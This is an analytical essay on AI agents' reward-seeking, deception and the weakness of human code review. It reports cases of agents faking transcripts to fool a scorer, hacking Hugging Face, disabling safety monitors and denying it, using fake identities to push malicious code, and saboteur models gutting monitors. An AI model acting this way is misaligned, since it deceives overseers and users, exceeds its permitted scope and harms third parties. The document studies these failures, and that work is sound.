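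The two views predict different behaviour when you tell a model that its grader has changed. A model with a habit of ticking every item should keep ticking them, while a reward-seeker should change its behaviour as soon as it believes you. The o3 results fit a reward-seeker, at least for late versions without safety training. Greenblatt's observation that models barely try on conceptual and writing tasks fits less well, because a reward-seeker would normally try to guess how someone might grade the work. But if the grader penalises length and can't recognise quality, making little effort may earn the best score. A single model can also have both motives, and Greenblatt describes apparent-success-seeking as similar to reward-seeking but less unified.

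Redwood Research suggests that developers might be able to redirect a reward-seeking model just by accurately describing a new scoring rule, provided they have been truthful about such rules before. A description would do much less to change a habit, which needs further training. Better grading helps in either case, because both explanations trace the problem to training that rewards work for looking good.

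### Developers' evidence and later models

Anthropic's assessments are more favourable than Greenblatt's. In the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the safety report published with the model, Anthropic called it its best-aligned model "on essentially every dimension we can measure". Greenblatt was sceptical, partly because the cards for Opus 4.5 and 4.6 had also led him to expect well-behaved models. He guessed that Mythos Preview was somewhat better, but noted that it still reward-hacked on about 20% of impossible tasks after clear instructions not to, much like earlier models. The two assessments don't flatly contradict each other, because models can improve on every measure Anthropic has while users who set harder tasks keep running into the same problems.

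An Anthropic system card, cited by Højmark and colleagues, describes a clear case of a devious error by one of the company's own models. A Claude Mythos model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers for a task, then submitted a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

Other signs appear only in a model's internal activity. During the training of Claude Opus 4.8, an Anthropic monitor that reads this activity found signs that the model was aware of a grader in about 5% of sampled attempts, including some where neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning mentioned grading. In Claude Fable 5, researchers found different internal patterns for tasks that were easier or harder to hack, and the difference grew during training. When they suppressed the pattern associated with graders, the model behaved differently and scored lower. This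 is good evidence that thoughts about the grader affected the model's work, though it doesn't show how often they made the work worse.

OpenAI's models show similar behaviour. METR, an independent evaluator, found that GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to extract information about a hidden test set. In METR's standard agent set-up, the model had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model METR had evaluated. OpenAI co-wrote the o3 study, whose researchers expect reward-seeking to increase as companies scale up RL. Højmark and colleagues recommend checking for it during training, and OpenAI is continuing the work with Apollo Research.

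Greenblatt's forecasts run until April 2027, and nobody seems to have repeated his tasks on the newest models, so the larger improvement he hoped for is still possible. But Claude Opus 5, Fable 5 and the GPT-5.6 models all came out after his essay, and each still misled the user in most of its incomplete file reviews on OverclaimBench. He gave a 45% chance that the problem would almost completely disappear, and these results make that look less likely than it did in April.

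## Whether AI agents deceive on purpose

A Claude Mythos model handed in a deliberately worse solution to avoid suspicion, which looks like a clear case of deceit. Some people would still deny that it deceived anyone, because they think a machine cannot intend anything. Their argument holds only if deception requires intent.

### Two views of deception

On the traditional view, you deceive people by trying to make them believe something you think is false. The software architect Brendan Dixon takes this view in Mind Matters' *Machines Never Lie but Programmers… Sometimes*, arguing that deception needs an intention and therefore a mind. Machines have no minds, according to Dixon, so a false output is a bug. Dixon imagines an engineer who reports that the company's product "lied" because its copy-and-paste command deleted a customer's text, and a manager who tells the engineer to fix the bug.

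On the functional view, a system deceives if it produces a false signal because such signals work. In the IEEE Spectrum article that Dixon was answering, Heather Roff wrote that AI agents can learn to hide information or give false information to reach a goal without understanding what deception is. A moth that looks like bark deceives birds in this sense. Dixon's example of the faulty copy-and-paste command doesn't count against Roff, because misleading the customer played no part in causing the fault and so the command isn't deceptive in this sense.

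Dixon also rejects materialism, the view that minds arise from matter, so readers who accept materialism will want another argument for why machines can't have minds. They can still hold that deception requires an intention, and ask whether anything in the model functions as one. In this weaker sense, an agent deceives on purpose, whether or not it is conscious, if it represents the truth, represents somebody who would act differently on learning it, and produces the falsehood for that reason.

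### Evidence of purpose

A model's written reasoning is the most direct evidence of whether it deceives on purpose. If an agent writes that it will hide something and then hides it, an innocent explanation is hard to find. But a model may not write down everything that influences it, and the newest models' reasoning is harder to interpret. According to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, OpenAI acknowledges in its documentation for GPT-6 Astra a "substantial decrease" in how well readers can monitor the model through its reasoning. A transcript with no sign of deception is therefore weaker evidence of innocence when it comes from GPT-6 Astra than when it comes from an older model.

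Researchers can also check whether a model behaves differently when it thinks someone is watching or grading it, as o3 did when it kept or broke its promise depending on what it believed about the grader. But to do this they have to change the text the model reads, which may change more than its beliefs about the audience. A mention of monitoring, for example, may just remind a model to be careful, even if it never meant to deceive.

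An agent's later explanation of its behaviour is unreliable evidence of whether it deceived on purpose. The news site Common Dreams describes an agent called CofounderGPT that kept claiming to have fixed a fault in a dashboard and invented data to support the claim. When the user complained, it replied, "I was rushing to fix the feed so you'd stop being angry." The model wrote this apparent confession after the event, in a conversation where the user's anger was plain, so it may be a plausible apology that has little to do with what produced the false data.

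Consistency across runs can count against simple carelessness, but a habit produces the same one-sided errors as a plan.

An agent gives better evidence of deliberate deception when it takes elaborate steps to mislead a particular audience and changes those steps when the audience reacts. Two incidents in July 2026 included roughly this behaviour.

### The Hugging Face break-in

OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must break into a piece of software through a specified weakness and retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves it got in. The agents ran separately and were not supposed to communicate. About 1,200 of them found a way to message each other, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Two METR researchers and Greenblatt, working on contract with METR, spent six days at OpenAI studying more than 70,000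 messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts. They published their findings in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

Some ExploitGym tasks are impossible by mistake, and agents given one started looking for ways to cheat. Within hours they could produce the right flag without breaking in. But they concluded from the benchmark's published paper that an automatic scorer would read their transcripts and reject a flag obtained the wrong way. So they tried to learn how the scorer worked, hoping to find clues at Hugging Face.

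METR had an AI model classify the motives of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour, allowing several motives for each. The model classified 97 as wanting information about the scorer or access to it, 89 as wanting solutions or other agents' records, and 21 as wanting to help their peers. The scorer was the main motive for about 60% of the agents, and solutions or records for about 30%. The researchers had no time to check these labels in detail. On this evidence, the attack was mostly an attempt to fool the scorer, with stealing answers as a secondary aim.

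The agents also worked on faking their own transcripts. At least a fifth of them expressed clear interest in this, and one considered leaving a "sanitized fake trajectory" for the scorer to find. At least 96 transcripts contain a false record of what a command returned, though all the examples the investigators saw were small, obvious tests.

As far as METR could tell, the scorer that worried the agents did not exist. OpenAI had not set up any check of the transcripts, so an agent could have passed by submitting the flag alone. This strengthens the case that the deception was deliberate. Training may have given the agents a general habit of pleasing graders, but their effort to fake transcripts makes sense only if they believed something would read them. They knew how they had obtained the flag, expected the scorer to reject it for that reason, and tried to hide the truth, which meets the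 weaker definition of deceiving on purpose.

When AI agents tried to deceive, their target was nearly always a program. Whenever METR found an agent reasoning about how to fake a transcript, the agent was trying to trick the automatic scorer. Searches for attempts to hide things from people found only rare and fairly weak examples, such as a malicious code change submitted to Hugging Face with a harmless-sounding description. The agents also didn't seem interested in altering their written reasoning, where anyone with the full transcript could read about the cheating.

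Many of the agents recognised that the attack was outside their task. One noted this and went on, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few held back. One refused to take part in what it called malicious activity. Another, which had found the login credentials used against Hugging Face, vetoed a plan to email a researcher for access because it counted as social engineering, which means manipulating people to get past security. Only three to six agents considered alerting a human, and none did.

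Some agents risked failing their own task to run experiments for the group. This is some evidence against Redwood Research's suggestion that a model seeking a high score on its current task has little reason to help another. Some of these agents believed they had already spoiled their chances by seeing the flag too early and so had little to lose. But agents also shared discoveries freely when doing so didn't help with their own task.

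The investigation had serious limits. OpenAI chose the period, agreed to only seven questions, and could remove non-public information from the report, although METR says the report notes any removal important to its conclusions. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) points out that the outside review covered only 7 to 13 July, but OpenAI has said agents were using unauthorised message boards in training from May. TNW, a technology news site, criticises the company for withholding an earlier case in which agents coordinated through a public German wiki. Training may have reinforced this behaviour, but METR's agreement with OpenAI excluded the question of how it arose.

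METR also relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, although that model had taken part in the attack. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary of the investigation, estimates the model's share of the activity at roughly 5%. The model mainly responsible was unreleased, and the investigators could not question it because OpenAI had blocked access to it. Several readers commenting on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, the version posted on the forum LessWrong, argued that the terms of the investigation were too restrictive, and one denied that the report was independent. Another pointed out that an AI model helping with the analysis had failed to say clearly that the malicious code change was deceptive. A reviewer that excuses other models would make deception of humans look rarer than it was, so this weakness matters most for METR's most reassuring finding.

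### Two weakened monitors

OpenAI attributes much of its agents' unwanted behaviour to persistence. It wrote in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) that long-running models have more opportunities to take unwanted actions because they keep going. OpenAI had paused internal access to one such model, then restored limited access with new tests and monitoring. In *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, Zvi Mowshowitz traces the trouble to training that taught the model to work for long periods without giving up, so it also kept going when it reached the limits of its sandbox, the closed environment it was supposed to stay in.

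Two cases from October 2026 are a harder test of this explanation. On 3 October, an agent running GPT-6.1 Sol switched off automatic alerts to OpenAI's security team while repairing a testing system. It had earlier received an instruction not to send messages while searching a chat program's history, and it treated this as a reason to silence the alerts. On 6 October, OpenAI discovered that a GPT-6 Astra agent had removed a program's monitor while moving the program, to match another version it was copying. The agent then told the user it had not removed the monitor.

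Two OpenAI agents that disabled their own monitoring had considered whether to keep the safeguards but read routine coding instructions as permission to weaken them, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). OpenAI said this might be "benign" over-persistence, but that it had no "satisfying explanation" yet. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) reports that the company has not determined whether the agents were overzealously obeying instructions or tend to evade monitoring. OpenAI has also seen several other agents launch software with monitoring switched off.

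Over-persistence is a reasonable explanation for the removals, since each agent had an instruction that seemed to justify what it did. But it doesn't explain the denial, because an agent that thought it had permission to remove the monitor had no obvious reason to hide the removal. A false answer to a direct question is also a worse sign than a flattering summary, since the older models that Greenblatt questioned usually admitted unfinished work as soon as he asked.

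Still, the agent may have lost track of an earlier change, or given the reassuring answer out of habit. OpenAI could test this by replaying the session many times with the monitor swapped for something unimportant, such as a colour scheme. Forgetfulness or habit would be the likelier cause if the agent falsely denied removing the colour scheme just as often, while false answers mainly about the monitor would suggest concealment. OpenAI says it is developing evaluations of whether its models tend to evade monitoring.

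### Fake identities in a UK test

In the Hugging Face case, an agent vetoed an email to a researcher because it would manipulate a real person. That same month, an agent showed no such restraint in a test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. AISI was running seven models on a cybersecurity challenge. It gave them internet access and switched off some of the developers' safety filters to see the most the models could do.

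AISI's *Incident Report* describes 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations in ten of the 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious sequence, a Mythos 5 agent tried to add malicious code to a public open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the change, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless and considered continuing under a new identity. A human maintainer rejected the code, and AISI has found no evidence of real harm.

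GPT-5.6 Sol's two actions came from one of its 35 runs. The other nine runs with such actions were among Mythos 5's 43, or 21%. That percentage is a poor guide to how often Mythos 5 would do this elsewhere. Most of the actions came from one agent's sustained effort, and the runs were not independent because later agents found and reused accounts that an earlier one had left behind.

Nobody had instructed the agent to deceive, and AISI concluded that the deception was a by-product of pursuing the task. When challenged, the agent tried to make its earlier activity look harmless. This is the best evidence that it deceived on purpose, because the response makes sense only as an attempt to change what people would think. A fixed habit might produce a fake profile, but it would be less likely to produce a new story after the first one failed.

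AISI does not know when the agent understood that it was acting in the real world. If it thought the maintainer was a character in an exercise, the fake identities were more like a bluff in poker than a lie. The case would then be less worrying evidence of how the model treats people it believes are real, but the maintainer would have faced the same malicious code either way.

The set-up also contributed. In some runs, an error in the instructions led the agent to believe that the challenge had no legitimate solution, though in others it behaved the same way with everything it needed. The law firm Pinsent Masons notes that AISI had not told the agents what they were forbidden to do online. The case came to light when AISI's own security team noticed unusual traffic leaving its systems, and the institute then had to admit that it had no live monitoring designed for the test. This is hard to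 reconcile with the suspicion of some commentators, also reported by Pinsent Masons, that the case was a publicity stunt by the developers. AISI's public wording was cautious. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* quotes it as finding signs of "potentially deceptive behaviours".

### The objection to "going rogue"

Ahmed (2026) argues in *‘Going rogue’* that headlines about agents "going rogue" use language that suits AI companies, because people who think of agents as independent will ask less about who built them. The neuroscientist Anil Seth told the BBC that the agents in the Anthropic case "were just doing exactly what human beings told them to do", and wrote that humanlike language makes control even harder. Ahmed also cites Kate Crawford, an AI researcher who warned earlier in the year of a "shell game" in which designers, deployers and customers each avoid responsibility.

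Seth is right that the agents were working on tasks people had given them, but Mythos 5 itself came up with using fake identities to solve the cybersecurity challenge it was assigned. Calling that method deceptive doesn't necessarily excuse anyone. If an employee invents a fraud to meet a sales target, the employer may still be liable for setting the target and failing to supervise.

Asking about an AI agent's motives can make it easier to hold its developer responsible. After the Hugging Face break-in, METR called for companies to log such incidents and investigate the most serious ones. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants investigators to find out which "motives" drove the behaviour and how training and deployment produced them. The scare quotes leave open whether models have motives in the human sense, but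 answering these questions still means examining choices that people made.

### What developers conclude about their own models

Anthropic uses Claude to help build later versions of Claude, including by writing research code and monitoring other agents, so a model would have many chances to sabotage this work. The company's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report cites its pre-release audits as evidence that new models are unlikely to do so. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested whether such an audit would detect a saboteur.

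Researchers at Anthropic trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage the company. They instructed a model to do harm, recorded what it did, removed the instruction from the transcripts and trained the three versions on them. One version was also trained on invented documents in which Claude turns against Anthropic over the company's misconduct. Two harmless versions served as a comparison. An AI agent acting as an auditor then generated about 2,100 test conversations with the models, and a human researcher had two hours to examine the results without knowing which models were which.

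The human classified all five models correctly, giving each of the three saboteurs a more than 97% chance of being one and each harmless model less than 50%. Working alone, the automated auditor flagged only one saboteur. It had nearly always spotted the sabotage in its notes on individual conversations, but it lost the evidence when it combined thousands of notes into an overall report and average scores. The harmless models also behaved more erratically than the released Sonnet 4.5, which made the saboteurs harder to tell apart from them. Treutlein and colleagues believe the auditor would have succeeded alone if the harmless models had been as well behaved as the released one.

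In one conversation, a saboteur was asked to repair a crashing safety monitor. It emptied the monitor's lists of warning signs and reported the problem as fixed. In another, a saboteur refused an improper order to release a model. In its reasoning, it wondered whether the order was a test and considered that refusing "might build trust" and allow more sabotage later. An auditor who saw only the refusal would have counted it in the saboteur's favour.

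Catching all three saboteurs is encouraging, but the sample is very small. An audit that catches only 37% of such saboteurs would catch three in a row about one time in 20 (0.37³ ≈ 0.05). Treutlein and colleagues also did not train the saboteurs to hide from the audit. A model that recognised tests, or whose sabotage looked like honest mistakes, would be much harder to catch. The audit therefore supports Anthropic's view that its models at the time were not openly trying to sabotage it, but provides little evidence about models that scheme carefully.

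The loss of evidence in summaries may matter beyond that experiment. According to one LessWrong commenter, Anthropic's August 2026 risk report describes monitoring in which AI models summarise agents' work in several layers. The commenter worries that a model might describe another agent's behaviour too favourably, and that the people handling alerts would see only that description.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* calls that model the company's most aligned, but the same model powered the agent that removed a monitor and then denied doing so. The document describes a new test, based on the Hugging Face incident, that checks whether an agent goes beyond its permitted scope when given a hard or impossible task. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* says the company now also requires models to pass an alignment evaluation before its own staff can use them.

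### Scheming and local concealment

A scheming agent deliberately works against its developers or users to pursue its own goal, and hides that it is doing so. In local concealment, an agent hides a particular mistake, shortcut or forbidden action because the truth would get in the way of its current task. The two can look alike in a single session, but a schemer's goal would outlast the task, so it might do honest work for months while waiting for a better opportunity.

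| Case | Whom the agents misled or tried to mislead | Apparent purpose | Sign of a goal beyond the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face break-in | Mostly an automatic scorer | To pass the benchmark | Some agents risked their own task to help others |
| GPT-6 Astra and the monitor | The user | Unknown | None reported |
| Mythos 5 in the UK test | An open-source maintainer and others | To solve the challenge | None reported |

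The most interesting exception is that the Hugging Face agents helped each other, which could be a step towards a shared goal that lasts longer than one run. But nearly all their joint projects were meant to help agents pass ExploitGym, so the evidence fits a group cheating on an exam better than a plan against OpenAI.

Reports from ordinary users add many cases but little evidence of scheming. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, with government-funded support from AISI, collected nearly 700 incidents that people had posted on X between October 2025 and March 2026. It called them scheming, a label that covered both lying to users and disobeying them. Common Dreams reports that such incidents became nearly five times as frequent over the period, and that most were low-stakes. In several, agents claimed to have finished work they had not done. In another, xAI's Grok falsely told a user for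 months that human teams were reviewing the user's suggested edits to its online encyclopedia, and made up ticket numbers and waiting times.

These posts can't show how common deception is. People are more likely to post surprising conversations than dull ones, and if posts and users both increased fivefold, the number of posts per user would stay the same. Grok's behavior was persistent, but a model could invent a review process to satisfy a user without having a goal beyond the conversation. The researchers described the incidents as precursors that could develop into more strategic scheming.

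The closest thing to scheming so far has appeared in experiments that create the conditions for it, such as those with Anthropic's saboteurs or with the model that learned to cheat and then sabotaged code for detecting reward hacking. These experiments show that a model can behave this way, but not that ordinary training has produced a released model that does.

A successful schemer would leave little evidence, so the lack of evidence is only partly reassuring. But today's agents are often careless about hiding things. They wrote openly about cheating at ExploitGym, and the GPT-6 Astra agent denied a change that anyone could find in the code. If many released models were pursuing hidden long-term goals, some would probably have given themselves away through similar carelessness. This argument will weaken as models get better at concealment and their reasoning gets harder to read.

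## Why human reviewers miss faults in AI-written code

Anyone who read the code could have caught the GPT-6 Astra agent's false denial about the monitor, and reading the code is the reviewer's job. Most tools show the deleted and added lines next to the author's description, and the reviewer has to decide whether the changes do what the description claims without breaking anything else. A pull request doesn't normally include the agent's transcript, so the reviewer has only the code and the agent's account of it.

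### What review caught before AI

Code review began as a slow, formal procedure. According to *The End of Code Review* (2026), Michael Fagan introduced it at IBM in 1976 as a six-stage "inspection" that could take up to 3% of a project's total effort. *Do Code Review Measures Explain the Incidence of Post-Release Defects?* (2020) reports that on the IBM system Fagan studied, inspectors found 38 defects per thousand lines of code and unit tests found another 8. Inspection therefore found 82% of the known defects, though nobody could count the ones that both checks missed.

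*A literature survey of the quality economics of defect-detection techniques* (2016) collected results from many studies of reviews and inspections. They caught between 8.5% and 92.7% of defects, with a median of 30%, while the median for testing was 47%. In the only study the survey found that compared types of fault, inspectors missed about 29% of faults in calculations and 79% of faults in how the program handled its data.

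Teams did most of those inspections. *What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today* (2016) estimates from commercial inspection records that one person working alone would catch only 20% to 40% of errors. Modern review, in which one or two colleagues read a change at their own desks, is closer to inspection by one person than to Fagan's six stages. *The End of Code Review*, which argues that agents should replace human inspection, cites research at Microsoft which found that reviews rarely catch deep errors of logic and are mainly useful for spreading knowledge and keeping code maintainable.

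An experiment from just before coding agents arrived shows that reviewers can be much better at finding some faults than others. Braz, Fregnan and colleagues (2021), in *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, asked 146 people, at least 105 of whom had three or more years of professional experience, to review a change of about 140 lines, without mentioning security. The code contained an ordinary bug, which 76 people found, and one of two security holes, both caused by trusting whatever the user typed in. One hole allowed SQL injection, a well-known attack in which someone enters a database command where the program expects ordinary data, and 52 of the 80 people who received it found it. The other was a missing check on a number, which let a user gain by entering a negative amount, and only 14 of the 66 people who received it found it.

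The researchers then told those who had missed the vulnerability that the change contained one. Twenty found it on a second look, but 60 still did not.

Only about a fifth of these reviewers found the less familiar kind of mistake. If an agent learned to avoid textbook mistakes but kept making the less familiar kind, reviewers would miss a larger share of its faults even if they worked just as carefully.

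### Code without signs of struggle

Programmers who don't fully understand their code tend to leave signs, such as vague names, half-removed experiments or a comment admitting that they don't know why something works. An experienced reviewer reads more carefully after seeing these signs. A language model has learned to produce text that looks like good code, so it can write clear names and tidy comments even when the logic is wrong, as when Copilot invented a checksum that looked like any other.

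Spinellis (2026) adds in *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard* that programming without AI tests the programmer's understanding. People who don't understand a system usually can't get a change to work in it, so a working change is some evidence that its author understood the system. But an agent's change can pass all the tests without any person having understood it. Reviewers must then judge their own understanding of the code, and people are bad at this. Spinellis cites research on the "illusion of explanatory depth", in which people overestimated how well they could explain devices such as sewing machines and photocopiers.

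But reviewers who know that an AI wrote the code may become more suspicious. A game developer in one experiment said that if a person had written strangely complex code, "there's probably a reason behind it", but the same code from an AI would immediately stand out as odd.

That experiment, *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues, 2026), tested whether such suspicion changes how people read code. The researchers tracked the eyes of 32 software practitioners as they reviewed four Python files. People had written all the code, apart from faults that the researchers added, but some passages were labelled as AI-generated. Each passage had the label for some participants and not for others.

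Participants spent longer looking at labelled code, up to 60% longer for one complex passage. But their eyes moved across it in jumps of about the same length, which the researchers take as a sign that participants read it no more closely. Many had said they reviewed the labelled code more thoroughly. The researchers did not count the faults people found, so the extra time may still have helped.

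### Explanations that steer attention

A confident explanation can lead a reviewer to ask the wrong question. The security company Trail of Bits makes Vendetect, a program that searches two projects for copied code. In the company's *Can chatbots craft correct code?*, the engineer who developed Vendetect describes how a user asked Claude for help after the program crashed. Claude blamed a recursive function, meaning one that calls itself, which was reasonable because a Python program can crash if such calls nest too deeply. Claude submitted a detailed bug report and an extensive pull request that replaced the recursion with a loop.

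The engineer reviewed the pull request months after writing the original function and found the explanation plausible. The new code stopped the crash, but Vendetect now produced no output and its unit tests failed.

The engineer went back to the old code and found the real cause after a few minutes of debugging. The user's project contained two files whose names differed only in capitalisation, and a Mac normally treats such names as identical. Git, the program that keeps the project's history, had reported an error, and Vendetect had shown it with a long technical trace, which made it look as if Vendetect itself had crashed. The recursive function was harmless because its inputs never made it call itself more than a few times.

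Claude's mistake looks foolish, since Claude lacked context about the inputs and the file system, and nothing suggests it designed the fix to get past a reviewer. But its explanation made the crash the obvious thing to check, and the crash had stopped. The engineer caught the fault by running the program and its tests. A reviewer who only read the explanation and confirmed that the crash was gone would probably have approved the change.

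Reviewers value clear explanations, which may make them vulnerable to wrong ones. Iannone, Camporese and colleagues (2026), in *Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches*, gave 111 students and 14 professionals four real vulnerabilities, each with two possible fixes. Besides correctness, participants favoured fixes that preserved the program's features, looked easy to install and made clear how they removed the vulnerability. When told that a person had written one of the fixes, some participants switched to it, although AI models had written both. The experiment measured which fix participants preferred, not whether they could spot a bad one. But a preference for human work offers little protection if reviewers are also drawn to clear explanations, because a model can write one for a bad fix as easily as for a good one.

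An older experiment, in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024), measured how much starting from an AI's review narrows a human reviewer's search. Twenty-nine developers looked for planted problems in small programs, sometimes starting from nothing and sometimes from a review by GPT-4. They found a median of 50% of the problems either way. GPT-4's reviews already listed 42% on average, so the developers added little to them. They also concentrated on the lines GPT-4 had flagged. Across the same number of reviews, they commented on 371 different lines when they started from its review and 484 when they started from nothing.

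A work report can steer a reviewer in the same way. If it lists 16 converted tests, the reviewer would naturally check those 16, which don't include the test that the AI deleted.

### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency of people to accept a machine's output and check it less than they should. According to Spinellis, it can lead people to accept a wrong suggestion, such as a duplicated routine, or to overlook a problem the machine didn't flag, such as a missing test. One unchecked mistake can also lead to others. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) gives the example of an agent that links a small change to the wrong bug report. If the change's author accepts the link without checking, later agents may summarise the change in the wrong context and assign reviewers with the wrong expertise.

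*Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (Perry, Srivastava and colleagues, 2022) found that people who used an early OpenAI model wrote less secure code than people without it, yet were more likely to believe their code was secure. That model was far weaker than today's agents, so the experiment is now mainly of historical interest.

*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) examined real reviews by 400 people, each of whom reviewed at least ten pull requests by agents in the first seven months of 2025. Approvals rose from 30.1% of reviews in the earlier half of their reviews to 36.8% in the later half. When all the reviews were sorted into tenths by the reviewer's experience at the time, approvals rose from 27.9% in the lowest tenth to 42.4% in the highest. Part of that larger rise may come from differences between reviewers, since only the most active had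 done enough reviews to reach the highest tenth. Comments on specific lines fell by 22% from the lowest tenth to the highest, and they fell most among reviewers whose approval rate had risen.

Approvals of AI-written code may have risen because the agents improved. Developers updated them during 2025, and the study did not measure code quality. Approvals of human changes in the same projects fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June, so reviewers did not simply become more lenient towards everyone. Yu and colleagues think the best explanation is that reviewers approved code out of habit as their workload grew, because reviewers who had merely learned to trust good code should have kept inspecting it as closely. But reviewers also write fewer comments when they find fewer problems, so better code could explain the decline in comments too.

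Other studies find that reviewers discuss AI-written code more. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) reports that human reviewers exchange 11.8% more rounds of comments on it than on human-written code. Automation bias is therefore not universal. The extra discussion may mean that reviewers scrutinize AI-written code more closely, or only that the code is harder to follow.

Human oversight looks weak when an agent is trying to mislead. In *Coding With "Enemy"*, a study for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, over 100 developers worked with AI agents that sabotaged their projects, and 94% did not notice.

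### More changes than reviewers can read

A reviewer with too much to read can read faster, skip some changes or let the queue grow. Inspectors who read faster are known to find fewer errors. *Sarbanes-Oxley* (2008), a paper on checking spreadsheets that draws on research about code inspection, cites a study in which detection dropped sharply when inspectors sped up from 150 to 750 lines an hour. In another study, hasty inspectors found errors in 1.3% of lines, compared with 2.0% for careful ones.

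The engineer who is now responsible for 4,500 lines a day would need 30 hours to read one day's code at 150 lines an hour. Reading it at 750 lines an hour would take six hours, leaving little of the working day for anything else.

A simple formula shows what happens when volume rises and attention falls:

escaped faults = number of changes × share that are faulty × (1 − catch rate)

Suppose a team makes 100 changes a month, one in ten is faulty, and reviewers catch 60% of the faulty ones, which is optimistic for someone reviewing alone. They miss four of the ten faulty changes. An agent then doubles the output to 200 changes with the same share of faults, and the rushed reviewers catch only 40%. They now miss 12 of the 20 faulty changes.

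| Changes | Faulty changes | Catch rate | Caught | Escaped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 60% | 6 | 4 |
| 100 | 10 | 40% | 4 | 6 |
| 200 | 20 | 60% | 12 | 8 |
| 200 | 20 | 40% | 8 | 12 |

Output has doubled but escaped faults have tripled, because reviewers now miss 60% of faults, 1.5 times the 40% they missed before. To get back to four escaped faults a month, reviewers would have to catch 80% of faulty changes, with half as much time to review each change. A better agent could also make up for the weaker review, but if reviewers still caught only 40% of faulty changes, the agent would have to cut the share of changes that are faulty from 10% to about 3.3%.

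### A company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a medium-sized software company going through such a change. In June 2025, its chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of pull requests merged (accepted into the main codebase) per engineer within a year. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

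The company reached its target after ten months. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, and the median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines. The total number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold but the number of reviewers only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer's load roughly doubled.

| Share of pull requests | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
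| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Reviewed by an AI tool | 19% | 84% |

About half of all pull requests got a person's approval with no comment, both before and after. The typical reviewer gave about twice as many of these silent approvals as before but wrote no more reviews with comments, so most of the extra work went into reviews that show no sign of scrutiny. Some of those reviewers may still have read the code carefully.

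The fall in coverage alone could cause a drop in the catch rate much like the one in the worked example. If human reviewers catch 60% of the faults in the changes they review, they catch 53% of all faults when they review 89% of changes (0.89 × 0.60) and 41% when they review 68%. These figures leave out the faults that AI reviewers caught, which may have made up for some or all of the loss.

Despite this, He and colleagues found that the share of pull requests that were reverts declined slightly. This is good evidence against a sudden collapse in quality. In the worked example, the share of changes with an escaped fault rises from 4% to 6%, which would increase the share of reverts by half if every escaped fault led to a revert.

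### Changes that nobody else reviews

Many agent-written changes in public projects get no review. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 pull requests by agents on GitHub and found that 61% had received no review from a person or a machine. The figure is less alarming given that many projects review very little. In projects with pull requests from both agents and people, 29% of the agents' pull requests went unreviewed, compared with 35% of the human ones.

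In those shared projects, a person took part in reviewing about 30% of the agents' pull requests and 31% of the human ones. But about a quarter of the human comments on agents' work were instructions to an AI tool, such as a request to fix something, compared with under 2% on human work. Some people were helping an agent produce the change, which may leave no independent reviewer to judge it.

Companies that build AI show a similar pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) looked at public projects from 224 organisations and measured the share of pull requests that had a formal review by a person other than the author. The rate held steady at about 80% for human-written changes and was typically 8.1 percentage points lower for AI-written ones. Weighting the results by contributor removed the gap, which suggests that a few very active people may account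 for it.

The share of unreviewed changes may also be falling. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues' *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) reports that the proportion of merged agent changes that no human had reviewed fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 14% by early 2026, the usual rate for human changes. This is compatible with the growing leniency that Yu and colleagues found, because people can review a larger share of changes while approving them more readily.

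The result also depends on who counts as a reviewer. The developer who had started the agent was the only person to examine 40.1% of agent changes, while 21.5% of human changes had no independent reviewer. Agent changes therefore get more independent review than human changes if that developer counts as a reviewer, but less if the developer counts as the author. Counting the developer as the author seems fairer when they wrote the request and want the job finished. They may not notice a misunderstanding in their own request, and Tufano and colleagues traced many faults in AI-written code to incomplete requests.

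### What reverts leave out

Many faults are never reverted, because somebody must first notice the fault, trace it to a particular change and decide to undo that change. If a faulty payment routine leaves a mismatch in the books, accountants may find it weeks later without knowing which change caused it. Security holes can stay hidden even longer. Nobody reverts a false work report, and a deleted test may go unnoticed until the feature it protected breaks.

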